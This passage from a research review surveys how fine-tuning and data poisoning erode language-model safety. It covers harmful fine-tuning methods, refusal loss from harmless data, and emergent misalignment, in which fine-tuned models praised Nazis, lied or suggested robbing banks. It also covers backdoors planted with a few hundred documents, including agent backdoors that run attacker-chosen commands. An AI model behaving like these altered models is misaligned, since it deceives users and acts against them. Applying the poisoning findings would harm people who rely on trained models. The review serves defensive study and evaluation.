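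The training used much more information than the prompt, because another language model, which could already tell harmful compliance from refusal, scored each of the many answers. A file containing one mild request would look unimportant to someone reviewing the training data, so the reward deserves at least as much attention as the prompts.

### Differences between fine-tuning methods

Most of these studies use one or two training methods, so they can't show how much the method matters. Zhang, Li and colleagues (*The Art of (Mis)alignment*, 2026) compared seven methods on four open models, using 390 harmful questions with answers. They then asked each altered model 1,900 other unsafe questions, and three judge models voted on whether each response was unsafe.

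Five of the methods (full fine-tuning, LoRA, QLoRA, AdaLoRA and IA3) train the model to imitate the harmful answers. QLoRA applies LoRA to a compressed copy of the model, AdaLoRA gives more capacity to the added matrices that seem to matter most, and IA3 trains only a small set of scaling factors. The other two methods, DPO and ORPO, train the model on pairs of answers in which one is preferred to the other. DPO uses only the comparison, while ORPO also trains the model to imitate the preferred answer.

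| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | GLM-4 9B | Gemma 2 9B | Average unsafe responses | Average general ability (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 35% | 53% | 25% | 2% | 29% | 74.7 |
| Full fine-tuning | 74% | 79% | 80% | 51% | 71% | Not reported |
| LoRA | 74% | 78% | 75% | 9% | 59% | 68.5 |
| QLoRA | 68% | 76% | 64% | 11% | 55% | 69.9 |
| AdaLoRA | 76% | 73% | 49% | 2% | 50% | 74.0 |
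| IA3 | 52% | 56% | 34% | 2% | 36% | 74.4 |
| DPO | 41% | 60% | 43% | 23% | 42% | 75.7 |
| ORPO | 76% | 77% | 69% | 80% | 75% | 73.6 |

On Llama and Mistral, LoRA did about as much damage as full fine-tuning, although it trains less than 1% as many parameters. LoRA also needed the least data. Training on 13 examples, one from each category of harm, made every model except Gemma 2 much more harmful. ORPO needed more examples but had the highest average harmfulness, almost entirely because of its effect on Gemma 2.

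Gemma resisted some fine-tuning methods but not others. Its rates stayed low under LoRA, QLoRA, AdaLoRA and IA3, and were low again when the researchers switched to the 100 examples from *Shadow Alignment*, but ORPO raised the same model's rate from 2% to 80%. The Microsoft team also altered Gemma 2 9B, along with 14 other models, using a single prompt. A developer who had tested Gemma 2 only with LoRA might have wrongly concluded that its safeguards were robust to fine-tuning.

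The ranking of methods is less certain than the finding that they differ. The study tested each method with only one set of training settings, and the imitation methods used a different learning rate from DPO and ORPO. A method that did little harm here might do more with other settings. The study also left out reinforcement learning and commercial models.

The table also shows why rates from different papers shouldn't be ranked together. Zhang, Li and colleagues found that the original Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe responses to 35% of their questions. In *Safety at One Shot*, the same model had an attack success rate of 1.5%. The first group asked about topics such as legal, financial and health advice, and the two groups used different judges. The rise after harmful training was about 39 percentage points in the first study and 94 in the second, so a reader who saw only one of them could misjudge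 how fragile this model is.

### What changed besides refusals

The obvious interpretation is that the training removed a barrier and taught the model little. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a policy brief by the team behind the GPT-3.5 experiment, takes this view. The altered models answered kinds of requests they had not been trained on, and ten examples could hardly have taught them so many subjects. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that some attacks get safeguarded models to comply without any training. The harmful knowledge must already have been in those models.

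When Russinovich and colleagues trained an image generator on sexual prompts, its rate of harmful images in that category rose from 56% to nearly 90%, but the effect on violent and disturbing images was smaller and less consistent. To explain the contrast with language models, they suggest that a language model already has the relevant abilities, which a shared tendency to refuse suppresses, whereas an image model may have to learn some of the concepts. They did not test this explanation directly.

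The models mostly kept their general ability, which also fits this interpretation. In *Shadow Alignment*, the models' average scores across six standard tests changed by between −1.0 and +2.6 points. Scores on individual tests changed more. After the one-prompt training, GPT-OSS-20B's score for following instructions fell from 0.69 to 0.59, though its scores for knowledge and mathematics rose. In the comparison of methods, much of the loss under LoRA came from Llama 3.1, which often stopped answering in the required format. On one reading test, 22% of its answers had the wrong format, so the scoring program could not mark them properly.

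Some results suggest that the training changed more than refusal. Russinovich and colleagues asked Gemma 3 12B to rate the harmfulness of 100 requests from 0 to 9, before and after training on the single prompt. The average fell from 7.97 to 5.96, and 93 of the requests got a lower rating. Because these ratings are self-reports, we can't tell from them whether the model came to represent harm differently or learned to give whatever answer goes with complying. The average after training was still in the upper half of the scale, so the model still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones.

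The training data also influenced which refusals disappeared. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, models that started with different strengths gave similar patterns of unsafe answers after effective training on the same data. Of the two datasets, one made the models much less safe on financial advice and the other had little effect there, although both contained financial examples. If training simply switched off a single refusal mechanism, the choice of harmful examples should have mattered less.

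These results don't show that the models' values changed broadly. Nearly all the safety tests used harmful requests and measured whether the model complied, so they provide little evidence about its attitudes or the quality of its ordinary advice. Assessing those requires separate tests, like the ones Domingues and colleagues used to measure eight behaviours. Broad bad behaviour does appear after some kinds of narrow training, as the next section explains, but a high attack success rate is not evidence of it.

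### What a reviewer should look for

The before-and-after refusal test should include requests from many categories that the new data does not cover, because a test limited to the subject of the training data would miss most of the damage. Some requests should be in other languages. Some should come late in a conversation, since Yang and colleagues found that the altered models usually kept giving unsafe answers over several turns. A good score on the intended task cannot replace this test, as the mathematics results show. Based on its experiment, Microsoft also advises teams to run safety tests alongside the usual tests of ability whenever they adapt a model.

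Screening the data helps, but how much depends heavily on the tool. Three automatic moderation tools flagged only 4% to 17% of the instructions and 17% to 27% of the answers in Qi and colleagues' 100 harmful examples. OpenAI's checks on fine-tuning data did not stop any of the 100, while GPT-4, working from a written policy, gave all of them the highest harm score. But none of the tools, including GPT-4, flagged the ten examples without explicit harm, which did nearly as much damage to GPT-3.5 Turbo after ten passes. OpenAI may have improved its checks since then, but a reviewer still has to test the finished model.

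A reviewer should also ask for the full training record, including the fine-tuning method, because it is hard to tell from the number of examples alone how much the model could have changed.

Even a careful refusal test can miss a deliberately hidden change. Qi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo with a backdoor and gave it their usual 330 instructions. It gave the most harmful kind of answer to 4.2% of them, not far above the original model's 1.8%. When they added the backdoor's trigger to the instructions, the rate was 63.3%. A reviewer who did not know the trigger would probably have approved the model, so passing the test is much weaker evidence of safety when nobody knows where the training data came from.

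## Fine-tuning on harmless or narrowly bad data

Most people who fine-tune a model only want it to do a task, such as writing database queries or summarising phone calls, and their examples (a calibration dataset in the looser sense) contain nothing that looks like an attack. Such data can still shift the model's values by weakening its refusals. If the data is bad in one narrow respect, such as giving wrong advice about car maintenance, it can produce much broader bad behaviour, known as emergent misalignment.

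### Refusals lost to ordinary tasks

In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang and colleagues also trained their three open models on harmless tasks alone and tested them on the same 330 harmful instructions. The table shows the attack success rates.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5% | 23.6% | 12.1% |
| School mathematics | 7.6% | 29.4% | 14.5% |
| Database queries | 18.5% | 34.5% | 27.0% |
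| Dialogue summaries | 30.9% | 45.2% | 33.9% |

These rates mean Llama answered 5 of the 330 instructions before training and 102 after learning to summarise dialogues. The three tasks rank in the same order for every model, which suggests that the kind of task matters. Some of the smaller differences, such as Qwen's rise from 12.1% to 14.5% after training on mathematics, may be due to chance.

Training on the database queries also affected a commercial model, GPT-4.1. Its rate rose from zero to 12.4%, while its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, stayed at about 86%. A second test makes it less likely that the judge was misreading odd-looking answers. GPT-4 rated Llama 2's answers to 520 other harmful prompts on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average rating rose from 1.00 to 2.45 after the same training.

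These public datasets are not tiny, with about 7,500 mathematics problems, 16,000 dialogues and more than 70,000 database queries. Training on them also did much less damage than training the same models on 100 harmful pairs. The damage isn't universal, since Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that mathematics training made one small Qwen model considerably safer.

Two recent studies give conflicting evidence on whether a hundred harmless examples can do serious damage. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models that had refused almost every harmful request. After 100 harmless examples, the attack success rate reached as much as 85.7%. Results were similar whether they picked the examples at random or chose those that seemed to conflict most or least with the model's safety training, so the effect does not depend on a few unlucky examples.

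In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) used ten times as many ordinary examples and found almost no effect. Their data came from a cleaned version of Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers that Guo's team also used. A judge model scored the answers to harmful prompts from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit help). On one standard set of prompts, the three models they trained averaged between 1.00 and 1.13.

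The training method probably explains part of the contrast. Wang's team used LoRA, which Guo's team found reduced the early damage, though it protected less well as the amount of data grew. Guo's team had also done the safety training for the model they analysed most closely, and that training may have been less thorough than a company's. The 85.7% figure is best read as a worst case. A developer who fine-tunes all the weights has more reason to worry about it than one who uses LoRA on a commercial chat model, but neither can assume that the model will still refuse harmful requests just because the data was harmless.

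### What predicts the damage

One possible factor is how closely the new data resembles the examples that taught the model to refuse. Companies rarely publish those examples, so for *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2026) built their own aligned models. They trained Llama 2 base models with 7 and 13 billion weights to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, using refusals from a pool of 7,774 harmful prompts. Some models learned from the 1,000 or 5,000 refusals most similar to a later fine-tuning task, some from the least similar, and some from a random selection.

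To measure resemblance, they ran the examples through a model and compared the last-token activations by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. Then they fine-tuned the aligned models on one of two harmless tasks, dialogue summaries or Alpaca, and tested them on harmful prompts.

The largest gap on a harmless task appeared in the 13-billion-weight model after training on dialogue summaries. It gave harmful answers to 80.3% of the prompts if its refusals had resembled the summaries, and to 70.0% if they had not. Across two model sizes, two tasks and two amounts of safety data, the low-similarity version was the safest in all eight comparisons, with a harmful-answer rate between 3 and 10 percentage points below that of the high-similarity version. The smaller gaps could easily be chance in a test with a few hundred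 prompts, but chance is less likely to explain the same result in all eight comparisons.

Similarity is still a weak predictor. In three of the eight comparisons, the randomly selected refusals did worse than the high-similarity ones, which the theory doesn't predict. The amount of safety data mattered more. When the 13-billion-weight model learned from the whole pool, its rate after fine-tuning on the dialogue summaries was 53.3%, compared with 70.0% for the best subset. Outside customers also have little use for the measure because they normally can't see the safety data. Hsiung and colleagues suggest that companies selling fine-tuning could use it to pick the least vulnerable of several models for a customer's task.

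*Safety Offset Learning* looks instead at how the model would have responded to the training prompts before training. If the model tends to refuse a prompt, perhaps because a harmless request sounds dangerous, training on a helpful answer teaches it to comply. Ordinary training on prompts it already answers does not teach it to refuse less. Wang and colleagues found that the learned compliance can carry over to requests that really are harmful. Training on harmless prompts that the model tended to refuse raised the average harm score to between 2.08 and 2.82, compared with 1.13 or below for ordinary data on the same prompts. Openly harmful data raised it to about 4.6 or 4.7.

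In a closer comparison, the researchers trained one model separately on four sets of 100 examples with identical answers. The original model refused 6% of the requests in the first set, 88% in the last, and intermediate shares in the other two. The higher the refusal rate, the higher the harm score after training, which rose from 1.07 for the first set to 2.03 for the last. Each result comes from a single training run, but the answers and the amount of training were the same, so the difference must come from the requests.

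The two obvious checks would have missed this. A moderation model flagged none of the examples, and the altered model refused ordinary harmless requests about as often as before (3.5%, up from 3.0%). A developer could also produce such data with good intentions, because the natural way to fix excessive refusal is to train the model to answer the harmless questions it wrongly refuses. Some datasets of this type did less damage in the study. Still, anyone who trains a model to refuse less should test it on harmful requests afterwards. A reviewer can also learn something useful by counting how many of the training prompts the original model refuses.

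### From insecure code to bad character

Betley, Tan and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment by accident and described it in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a version of which appeared in *Nature* in 2026. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with Python code and the assistant supplies code with an unrequested security flaw, without mentioning it.

The resulting model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with programming. It did not do so every time, and this team devised the usual eight questions to measure how often it did. Models with this problem also became less truthful, scoring 47.4% on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. When the team changed the training prompts so that the user asked for insecure code for educational purposes, the model showed no misalignment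 on the eight questions. The code was flawed in the same way, so the effect seems to depend on what the answer implies about the assistant that gives it.

In an OpenAI study, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight fields other than coding, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. For each field they generated 6,000 questions, each with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. Training on the wrong answers made the model more misaligned than training on insecure code did, while training on the correct ones did not make it misaligned. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and running a Ponzi scheme.

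They also defined misalignment more strictly than usual. They counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent towards people or promoted something illegal or unethical, so a wish for more power was not enough.

OpenAI repeated the training on a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. It became about as misaligned as the normal version, so emergent misalignment evidently doesn't require the loss of refusals. The team also produced emergent misalignment with reinforcement learning, by rewarding a reasoning model for wrong answers without giving it any malicious text to copy.

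### How few bad examples are enough

Six thousand examples is a small dataset for model training, but far more than the ten that removed GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026), from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, is the most careful study of how few examples can shift a model's values. The researchers used 5,900 examples from each of three OpenAI datasets, which contain wrong advice about cars, careers and education. Most of their experiments fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open model. They repeated each filtering experiment 12 times, with four random starting points and three orderings of the data, so one lucky run could not decide the result.

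Each model answered 44 questions ten times each, and a judge model scored the answers from 0 to 9. Answers that scored below 3 counted as misaligned. The judge considered more than 95% of the original model's answers aligned. After one pass through the bad career advice, about 45% of its answers were misaligned.

The team then trained on parts of the data. The numbers of updates in the table are calculated from the size of each set and the study's batch size of 16.

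| Training data | Distinct examples | Updates | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full dataset, one pass | 5,900 | About 370 | About 45% for career advice |
| 5% of the data, one pass | 295 | About 19 | Roughly the same as the full dataset |
| 1% of the data, one pass | 59 | About 4 | Little |
| Most influential 1%, repeated | 59 | About 370 | Most of the full dataset's effect |
| Least influential 1%, repeated | 59 | About 370 | Barely above the original model |

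The one-pass runs changed the number of examples and the number of updates together, so they can't on their own place the threshold between 59 and 295 examples. A single pass over 59 examples, 1% of the data, gave the model only four updates, and the study's procedure takes ten to warm up to the full learning rate. When the team repeated the most influential 59 examples to match the length of the full run, most of the misalignment returned. The failure of 1% in a single pass is therefore better evidence about how much training is needed than about how many examples are.

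The 59 examples were far from typical, however. To find them, Paulo and colleagues first trained a model on all the bad advice and had the judge score its answers to the test questions. They then estimated how strongly each training example's effect on the weights pointed towards misaligned answers. The selection therefore relied on the whole dataset and an already misaligned model. Someone who wrote 59 pieces of bad career advice without these might get a result closer to the last row of the table.

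The choice of examples mattered at larger sizes too. One selection of 5% of the data produced a misalignment rate of 60%, and another produced 20%. Removing a random fifth of the career data changed almost nothing. Removing the most influential fifth lowered the rate from 45% to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. Deleting examples of bad advice can therefore make a dataset more harmful if the most influential ones remain. Adding more bad advice to a small selection also tended to lower the rate.

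Influential examples are hard to recognise by reading them, though they tended to be more overconfident and more plainly wrong. One of the most influential told a landscaper who wanted to become an interior designer to skip all courses and watch home renovation programmes for six months. One of the least influential recommended a beginner's course to an engineer with 14 years of experience. Selecting data by such qualities produced smaller differences in misalignment than selecting it by influence score, and the researchers say they have no convincing explanation for what makes an example influential.

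In OpenAI's experiments, subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. Models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more satirical or absurd answers, which OpenAI's judge set aside as incoherent, and this may explain part of the disagreement between studies.

All the models became misaligned, including several from the Qwen and Llama families, but the most influential examples differed between models. Rankings of the examples by influence correlated at about 0.75 to 0.85 between runs of the same model. Between different models, the correlation was usually 0.3 to 0.6 on the car advice and sometimes negative on the other two datasets. A list of dangerous examples drawn up for one model is therefore only a rough guide for screening another model's training data.

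About a third of the test questions behind the 45% rate ask for safety advice, such as what to do about a pan of burning oil, and the altered models did worst on those. A model that has learned to give bad career advice and now gives bad fire advice has generalised, but less far than one that praises dictators. Misalignment also rose, but by less, on questions about the model's opinions and everyday personal problems. The 45% rate therefore isn't comparable with the rates of around 5% that other studies report from the usual eight questions.

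### When most of the data is good

Because real datasets seldom consist entirely of bad advice, the OpenAI team mixed correct and incorrect answers in different proportions, in sets of 6,000 examples. Misalignment appeared once 25% of the health answers (1,500 examples) were subtly wrong. With code, mild misalignment appeared at 75% (4,500 examples). The team warns that 25% is not a lower limit, because earlier poisoning studies changed models' behaviour with much smaller shares of bad data.

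In the same experiment, a change inside the model appeared at a lower share of bad data than misaligned behaviour did. The team used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations down into simpler features, in this case about 2.1 million. One feature, which the researchers named the "toxic persona", responds most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the misbehaviour of altered models. When 5% of the data in the mixture was bad (300 examples), this feature was already clearly more active, although the misalignment score was still zero.

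An internal change without visible misbehaviour could be an early warning or a false alarm, and the evidence for a warning is fairly good. The feature separated every misaligned model from every aligned one across the datasets the researchers compared. It also became more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. That model scored zero on the main misalignment test but had become more deceptive on others. However, the researchers chose the feature by studying models they already knew to be misaligned, so how well it detects other kinds of bad behaviour is largely unknown.

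Later work suggests that a score of zero can be misleading at these proportions. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations, then asked it the usual eight questions with and without an instruction to format its answers as Python text. Without the instruction, it gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of its training data was insecure code. With the instruction, the rate was 22.3% when 20% of the data was insecure code and 25.0% when 90% was, and some misalignment appeared even at 5%.

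The same pattern appeared with recipes. In one dataset, only the recipes containing fish, a fifth of the total, were poisonous. The trained model gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip. GPT-4.1 trained on the educational version of the code dataset, which had looked safe in the original study, also gave misaligned answers when the test prompts mentioned an educational purpose.

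These results may also explain why OpenAI saw misalignment on plain questions at 75% insecure code, while Dubiński and colleagues saw almost none at 90%. OpenAI diluted the insecure code with secure code, so the model couldn't tell from a prompt's format which kind of answer to give. In the later study, the good examples were conversations, so the model could learn to behave badly on code prompts but well on anything that looked like a conversation, including plain questions.

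For a reviewer, the lesson is to write some test questions that imitate the format and subject of the training data, including the part that looks most suspicious. Good data mixed in with the bad may reduce the harm, but it can also hide what is left from a standard test. (Good data added afterwards seems to work quickly on the visible misalignment. OpenAI's team almost eliminated it within 35 updates.)

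### The case against treating it as a mystery

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation, and that the original model can be used to predict which prompts will bring it out. They took 822 prompts that people had sent to a public chatbot site, all of which a model could answer in a harmful way. For each prompt, they measured how far the original model's activations were from the average for the training data. Then they fine-tuned the model and had a judge rate its answers for "evilness" from 0 to 100.

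Prompts closer to the training data got more evil answers. Over 12 combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between distance and evilness averaged −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the original models. The relationship is probably weaker for single prompts, because the researchers averaged scores in groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer with the best result for each model, though the pattern held across many layers. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) likewise found, in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, that a model's activations before the narrow training could predict its alignment scores on individual questions afterwards.

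Li and colleagues tested the effect of format by rewriting bad medical advice as programming exercises, and insecure code as requests for advice, while keeping the content the same. The content caused less misalignment as code than as advice, by an average of 52.5%. Most test questions look like requests for advice, so they resemble the advice data more closely. This could explain why bad advice had seemed more potent than insecure code in earlier studies. It also means that a comparison between two datasets may reflect their format as much as their content.

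They also dispute that all these models acquire the same evil character. In one model, training on medical advice and on financial advice changed the activations in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.77. For medical advice and insecure code, the similarity was about zero. Removing the medical model's own "misalignment direction" cut its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the direction found in the insecure-code model raised the rate to 15.3%. Models that were only told to act evil showed no consistent link between distance and evilness.

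That seems to conflict with OpenAI's finding of a single persona feature that worked for both code and advice. The two groups studied different models with different tools, and neither result rules the other out. A model could have several features for bad characters and use them in different proportions depending on the data. OpenAI found roughly this when it looked beyond the strongest feature.

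The deflationary argument changes the explanation for the misbehaviour more than it changes the risk. Li's team also gave 2,000 chatbot prompts, unfiltered for harmful potential, to four models trained on insecure code, and the average evilness score was still 27.7 out of 100. The misbehaviour fades as prompts become less like the training data, but it remains substantial in ordinary use. The training data doesn't seem to need a harmful subject either. Training a Qwen model on the unpopular aesthetic tastes that Gupta and colleagues used as harmless data moved it in nearly the same direction as training it on bad medical advice (similarity 0.80). The misaligned answers they observed were therefore probably not just judging errors.

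Prediction also has practical limits because it requires the training data and the original model, and someone who downloads an altered model may have neither. Li's experiments covered only training on written answers, so the pattern may not hold for reinforcement learning. In one test, the researchers added a few random characters or words to the end of each of the usual eight questions, leaving the meaning essentially unchanged. Across 200 such variations, the average evilness score for the same question could differ by more than 50 points. Distance from the training data explained almost none of that variation, although a more elaborate measure fitted to the model's earlier answers did better. A tester who asks each question in only one wording could therefore get a reassuring or alarming result largely by chance.

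## Poisoned examples hidden in a large training set

In the experiments described so far, the people who ran the training chose all the examples. In a poisoning attack, an outsider plants a few examples in a much larger set of clean data that they don't control. The planted examples form a calibration dataset only in the looser sense. Researchers used to describe such attacks by the share of the data that the attacker controls, often 0.1%. Large models looked fairly safe by that measure, because an attacker would have to write and plant a billion tokens to control 0.1% of a trillion. Newer experiments suggest that for some behaviours the share hardly matters, and a few hundred documents can be enough.

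### The 250-document result

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch to separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from that of their share of the training data. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. The team trained each size on about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule of thumb for getting the most out of a given amount of computing. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount, which made eight combinations of model size and data. For each combination they planted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions, and they ran each setup with three random seeds.

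The planted documents taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The team measured success by comparing the perplexity of the model's output on 300 test prompts with and without the trigger. An increase above 50 meant visibly broken text. The increase passed 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100.

A planted document averaged 1,680 tokens, and the largest model trained on 260 billion tokens, so

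250 × 1,680 = 420,000 planted tokens

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

The same documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's 12 billion training tokens. That share was more than 20 times the larger model's, yet the backdoor worked about equally well in both.

In a second experiment, researchers continued training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. The amount of clean text the model had already seen made little difference either, as the backdoor took hold equally fast in copies from about a quarter of the way through pretraining, halfway through and almost at the end.

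The count refers to documents that the model trains on. An attacker would probably have to plant more, because crawlers miss pages and developers filter what the crawlers collect. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) developed a way to estimate how much planted text gets through crawling and filtering. They conclude that an attacker could plausibly poison pretraining data through public discussion areas on other people's websites.

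### Poisoned fine-tuning data

Souly and colleagues also ran fine-tuning experiments with a backdoor that removes refusals, which bears more directly on values than gibberish or German output does. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger and to refuse them otherwise. Success depended almost entirely on the number of poisoned examples, and varying the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made very little difference. GPT-3.5 Turbo showed the same pattern. In the language-switching version of the GPT-3.5 Turbo experiment, the backdoor passed 80% success with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the whole set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

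The team fitted an equation to the Llama results in which the number of poisoned examples needed for a given success rate grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size. This growth is so slow that, according to the equation, making the dataset a hundred times larger, from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, requires only three or four more poisoned examples. The researchers caution that other equations could fit the same results, so this one is a poor basis for predictions far outside the range they tested.

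The Llama experiment shows that adding unrelated harmless data does not dilute the poison, but it does not test what happens when refusals greatly outnumber poisoned examples. The clean data included harmful requests without the trigger, each followed by a refusal. The team always used exactly as many of these as poisoned examples and increased only the amount of unrelated harmless data.

*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) used a training set of 24,500 examples, of which 4,500 taught the model to refuse. Poisoning 2% of those 4,500, or about 90, was enough to create a backdoor, even though the rest were clean refusals. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time when the trigger was present and close to 0% when it was absent.

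A model with such a backdoor can even look too cautious to a tester who doesn't know the trigger. Souly's team tested a Llama model trained on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned. It complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and refused all of those without it. It also refused 39% of the harmless questions from XSTest, compared with 6% for the original model and 29% for a version fine-tuned without poison.

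### The hypothesis about sequential updates

Souly and colleagues noticed that when they packed more poisoned examples into each batch, it took more of them in total for the attack to work. They suggest that a model has to go through a certain number of sequential updates that contain poison. If 250 poisoned documents were scattered thinly through a pretraining run, they could influence almost 250 updates, compared with only five if they were packed into five batches. This could explain why clean data matters so little, since clean batches in between would do little to weaken the attack as long as they did not undo the effect of the poisoned ones.

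The size of each update matters too. In the language-switching experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo, raising the learning rate sixteenfold cut the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 90 to 20.

But the number of updates needed is probably not fixed either. Pythia learned its backdoor in about four updates when every example in the batch was poisoned, which took roughly 4,000 examples. Packing more poisoned examples into each batch can apparently make up for having fewer updates, though inefficiently. The team leaves the question open and says packing has an effect only when a batch holds many poisoned examples, which is unlikely in a realistic attack on web data.

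### Whether the poison survives later training

Companies put a model through alignment training before releasing it, so a backdoor also has to survive that training. The 72 models never went through it. Souly and colleagues tried a stand-in on the language-switching models, training them to answer German questions in English. This reduced the backdoor's success rate to almost zero in Pythia, and 100 such examples reduced it to below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo. These results are encouraging, but the stand-in is much simpler than a company's alignment training.

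*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) had already tested persistence more directly. The team trained models with up to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, poisoned 0.1% of the data, and then gave the models ordinary training for helpfulness and safety. A backdoor that made the models produce gibberish survived, even when only 0.001% of the data was poisoned, but the safety training overwrote one that made them comply with harmful requests. The trigger for that second backdoor still affected the models, but it often made them incoherent, and the team suspects that they were too weak to learn the full behaviour. Earlier work on "sleeper agents" had found that backdoors could survive safety training, but those researchers planted them after pretraining, by fine-tuning on a large amount of malicious data.

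Results from 2026 are more worrying for AI agents. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained three models on 100 billion tokens each, again with 0.1% poison, and turned them into agents that type commands into a computer. The later training contained no poison and consisted of imitation of good answers, preference training and reinforcement learning. They then tested whether a trigger made the agent issue a command chosen by the attacker. They counted a success if any of 32 tries produced the command, so the rates for a single try are lower. The table shows the results for the more effective of their two kinds of poison.

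| Model size | Trigger is ordinary text in the user's request | Trigger is a rare string planted in material the agent reads |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion weights | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion weights | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The largest model issued the command 92.0% of the time with the ordinary trigger, and later preference training and reinforcement learning barely changed that rate. Without a trigger, the poisoned models almost never issued the command, and their general ability matched that of clean models.

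Those rates required about 500,000 poisoned documents. When Hu and colleagues planted only 2,500, the largest model issued the command on 1.4% of prompts with the rare trigger. With 50,000, the rate was 0.8%, but each figure comes from a single run and the difference is probably noise. Even 2,500 documents, ten times the number that produced gibberish in the 72 models, had almost no effect. Planting a simple behaviour in a freshly pretrained model evidently takes far fewer poisoned documents than making an agent act on a trigger after alignment training.

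Preference training has deactivated some fine-tuning backdoors but only weakened others. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, clean preference training on harmlessness data deactivated the planted backdoor. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) reports that, in a reasoning model with 3 billion weights, preference training on 10,000 examples of mathematical reasoning lowered the attack's success rate but left it above 50%. The training also damaged the model's reasoning.

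A possible explanation is that later training removes a backdoor when it directly opposes the planted behaviour. Safety training opposes compliance with harmful requests, and training on English answers opposes switching to German. Training on mathematics or command-line work contains little that would correct a hidden response to a trigger. This is an inference from a few studies that used different models and methods, and the sleeper-agent results do not fully fit it. Still, it suggests that developers should check what later training covered before relying on it to have removed a backdoor.

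### When the count matters and when the share does

The constant-count result seems to conflict with experiments on emergent misalignment, where Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that misalignment appeared only when bad answers made up between 25% and 75% of the data. A plausible explanation, which none of these studies set out to test, is that a trigger keeps the poisoned and clean examples from contradicting each other, much as the code format did in the experiments of Dubiński and colleagues. If so, more clean data would not train the model to unlearn the planted behaviour. But in a mixture of good and bad health advice, similar questions get good answers in some examples and bad answers in others. These push the weights in opposite directions, so the proportion of each should matter.

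Two experiments described earlier give some evidence for the second half of this. In the EleutherAI study by Paulo and colleagues, about 300 pieces of bad advice made OLMo misaligned when they were the whole training set. In OpenAI's experiment, about 300 bad answers mixed with 5,700 good ones produced no visible misalignment. The comparison is only suggestive because the two teams used different models and tests.

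The best evidence for the first half comes from bad data with a recognisable cue. Saxena also mixed varying amounts of benign data into harmful medical advice that always came with a trigger. When the test questions included the trigger, a Qwen model's rate of misaligned answers fell only from 22.8% with no benign data to 18.5% with the largest amount. Dubiński and colleagues found similar results for GPT-4o, whose misalignment on code-like prompts hardly depended on the share of insecure code. The share mattered more for GPT-4.1, whose rate rose from 31.2% at a 20% share to 43.3% at 90%. A cue therefore weakens the effect of the share of bad data but doesn't always eliminate it.

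Poison that works without a trigger, even as a small share of the training data, is an awkward case for the explanation. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on 5,000 examples, made up of 25 to 100 hostile answers to questions about Joe Biden and passages from books. After five passes through the data, GPT-4 and GPT-4o scored close to the maximum for bias on new questions about Biden. Nothing in the book passages gave a different view of him, so the topic itself could have acted as a trigger.

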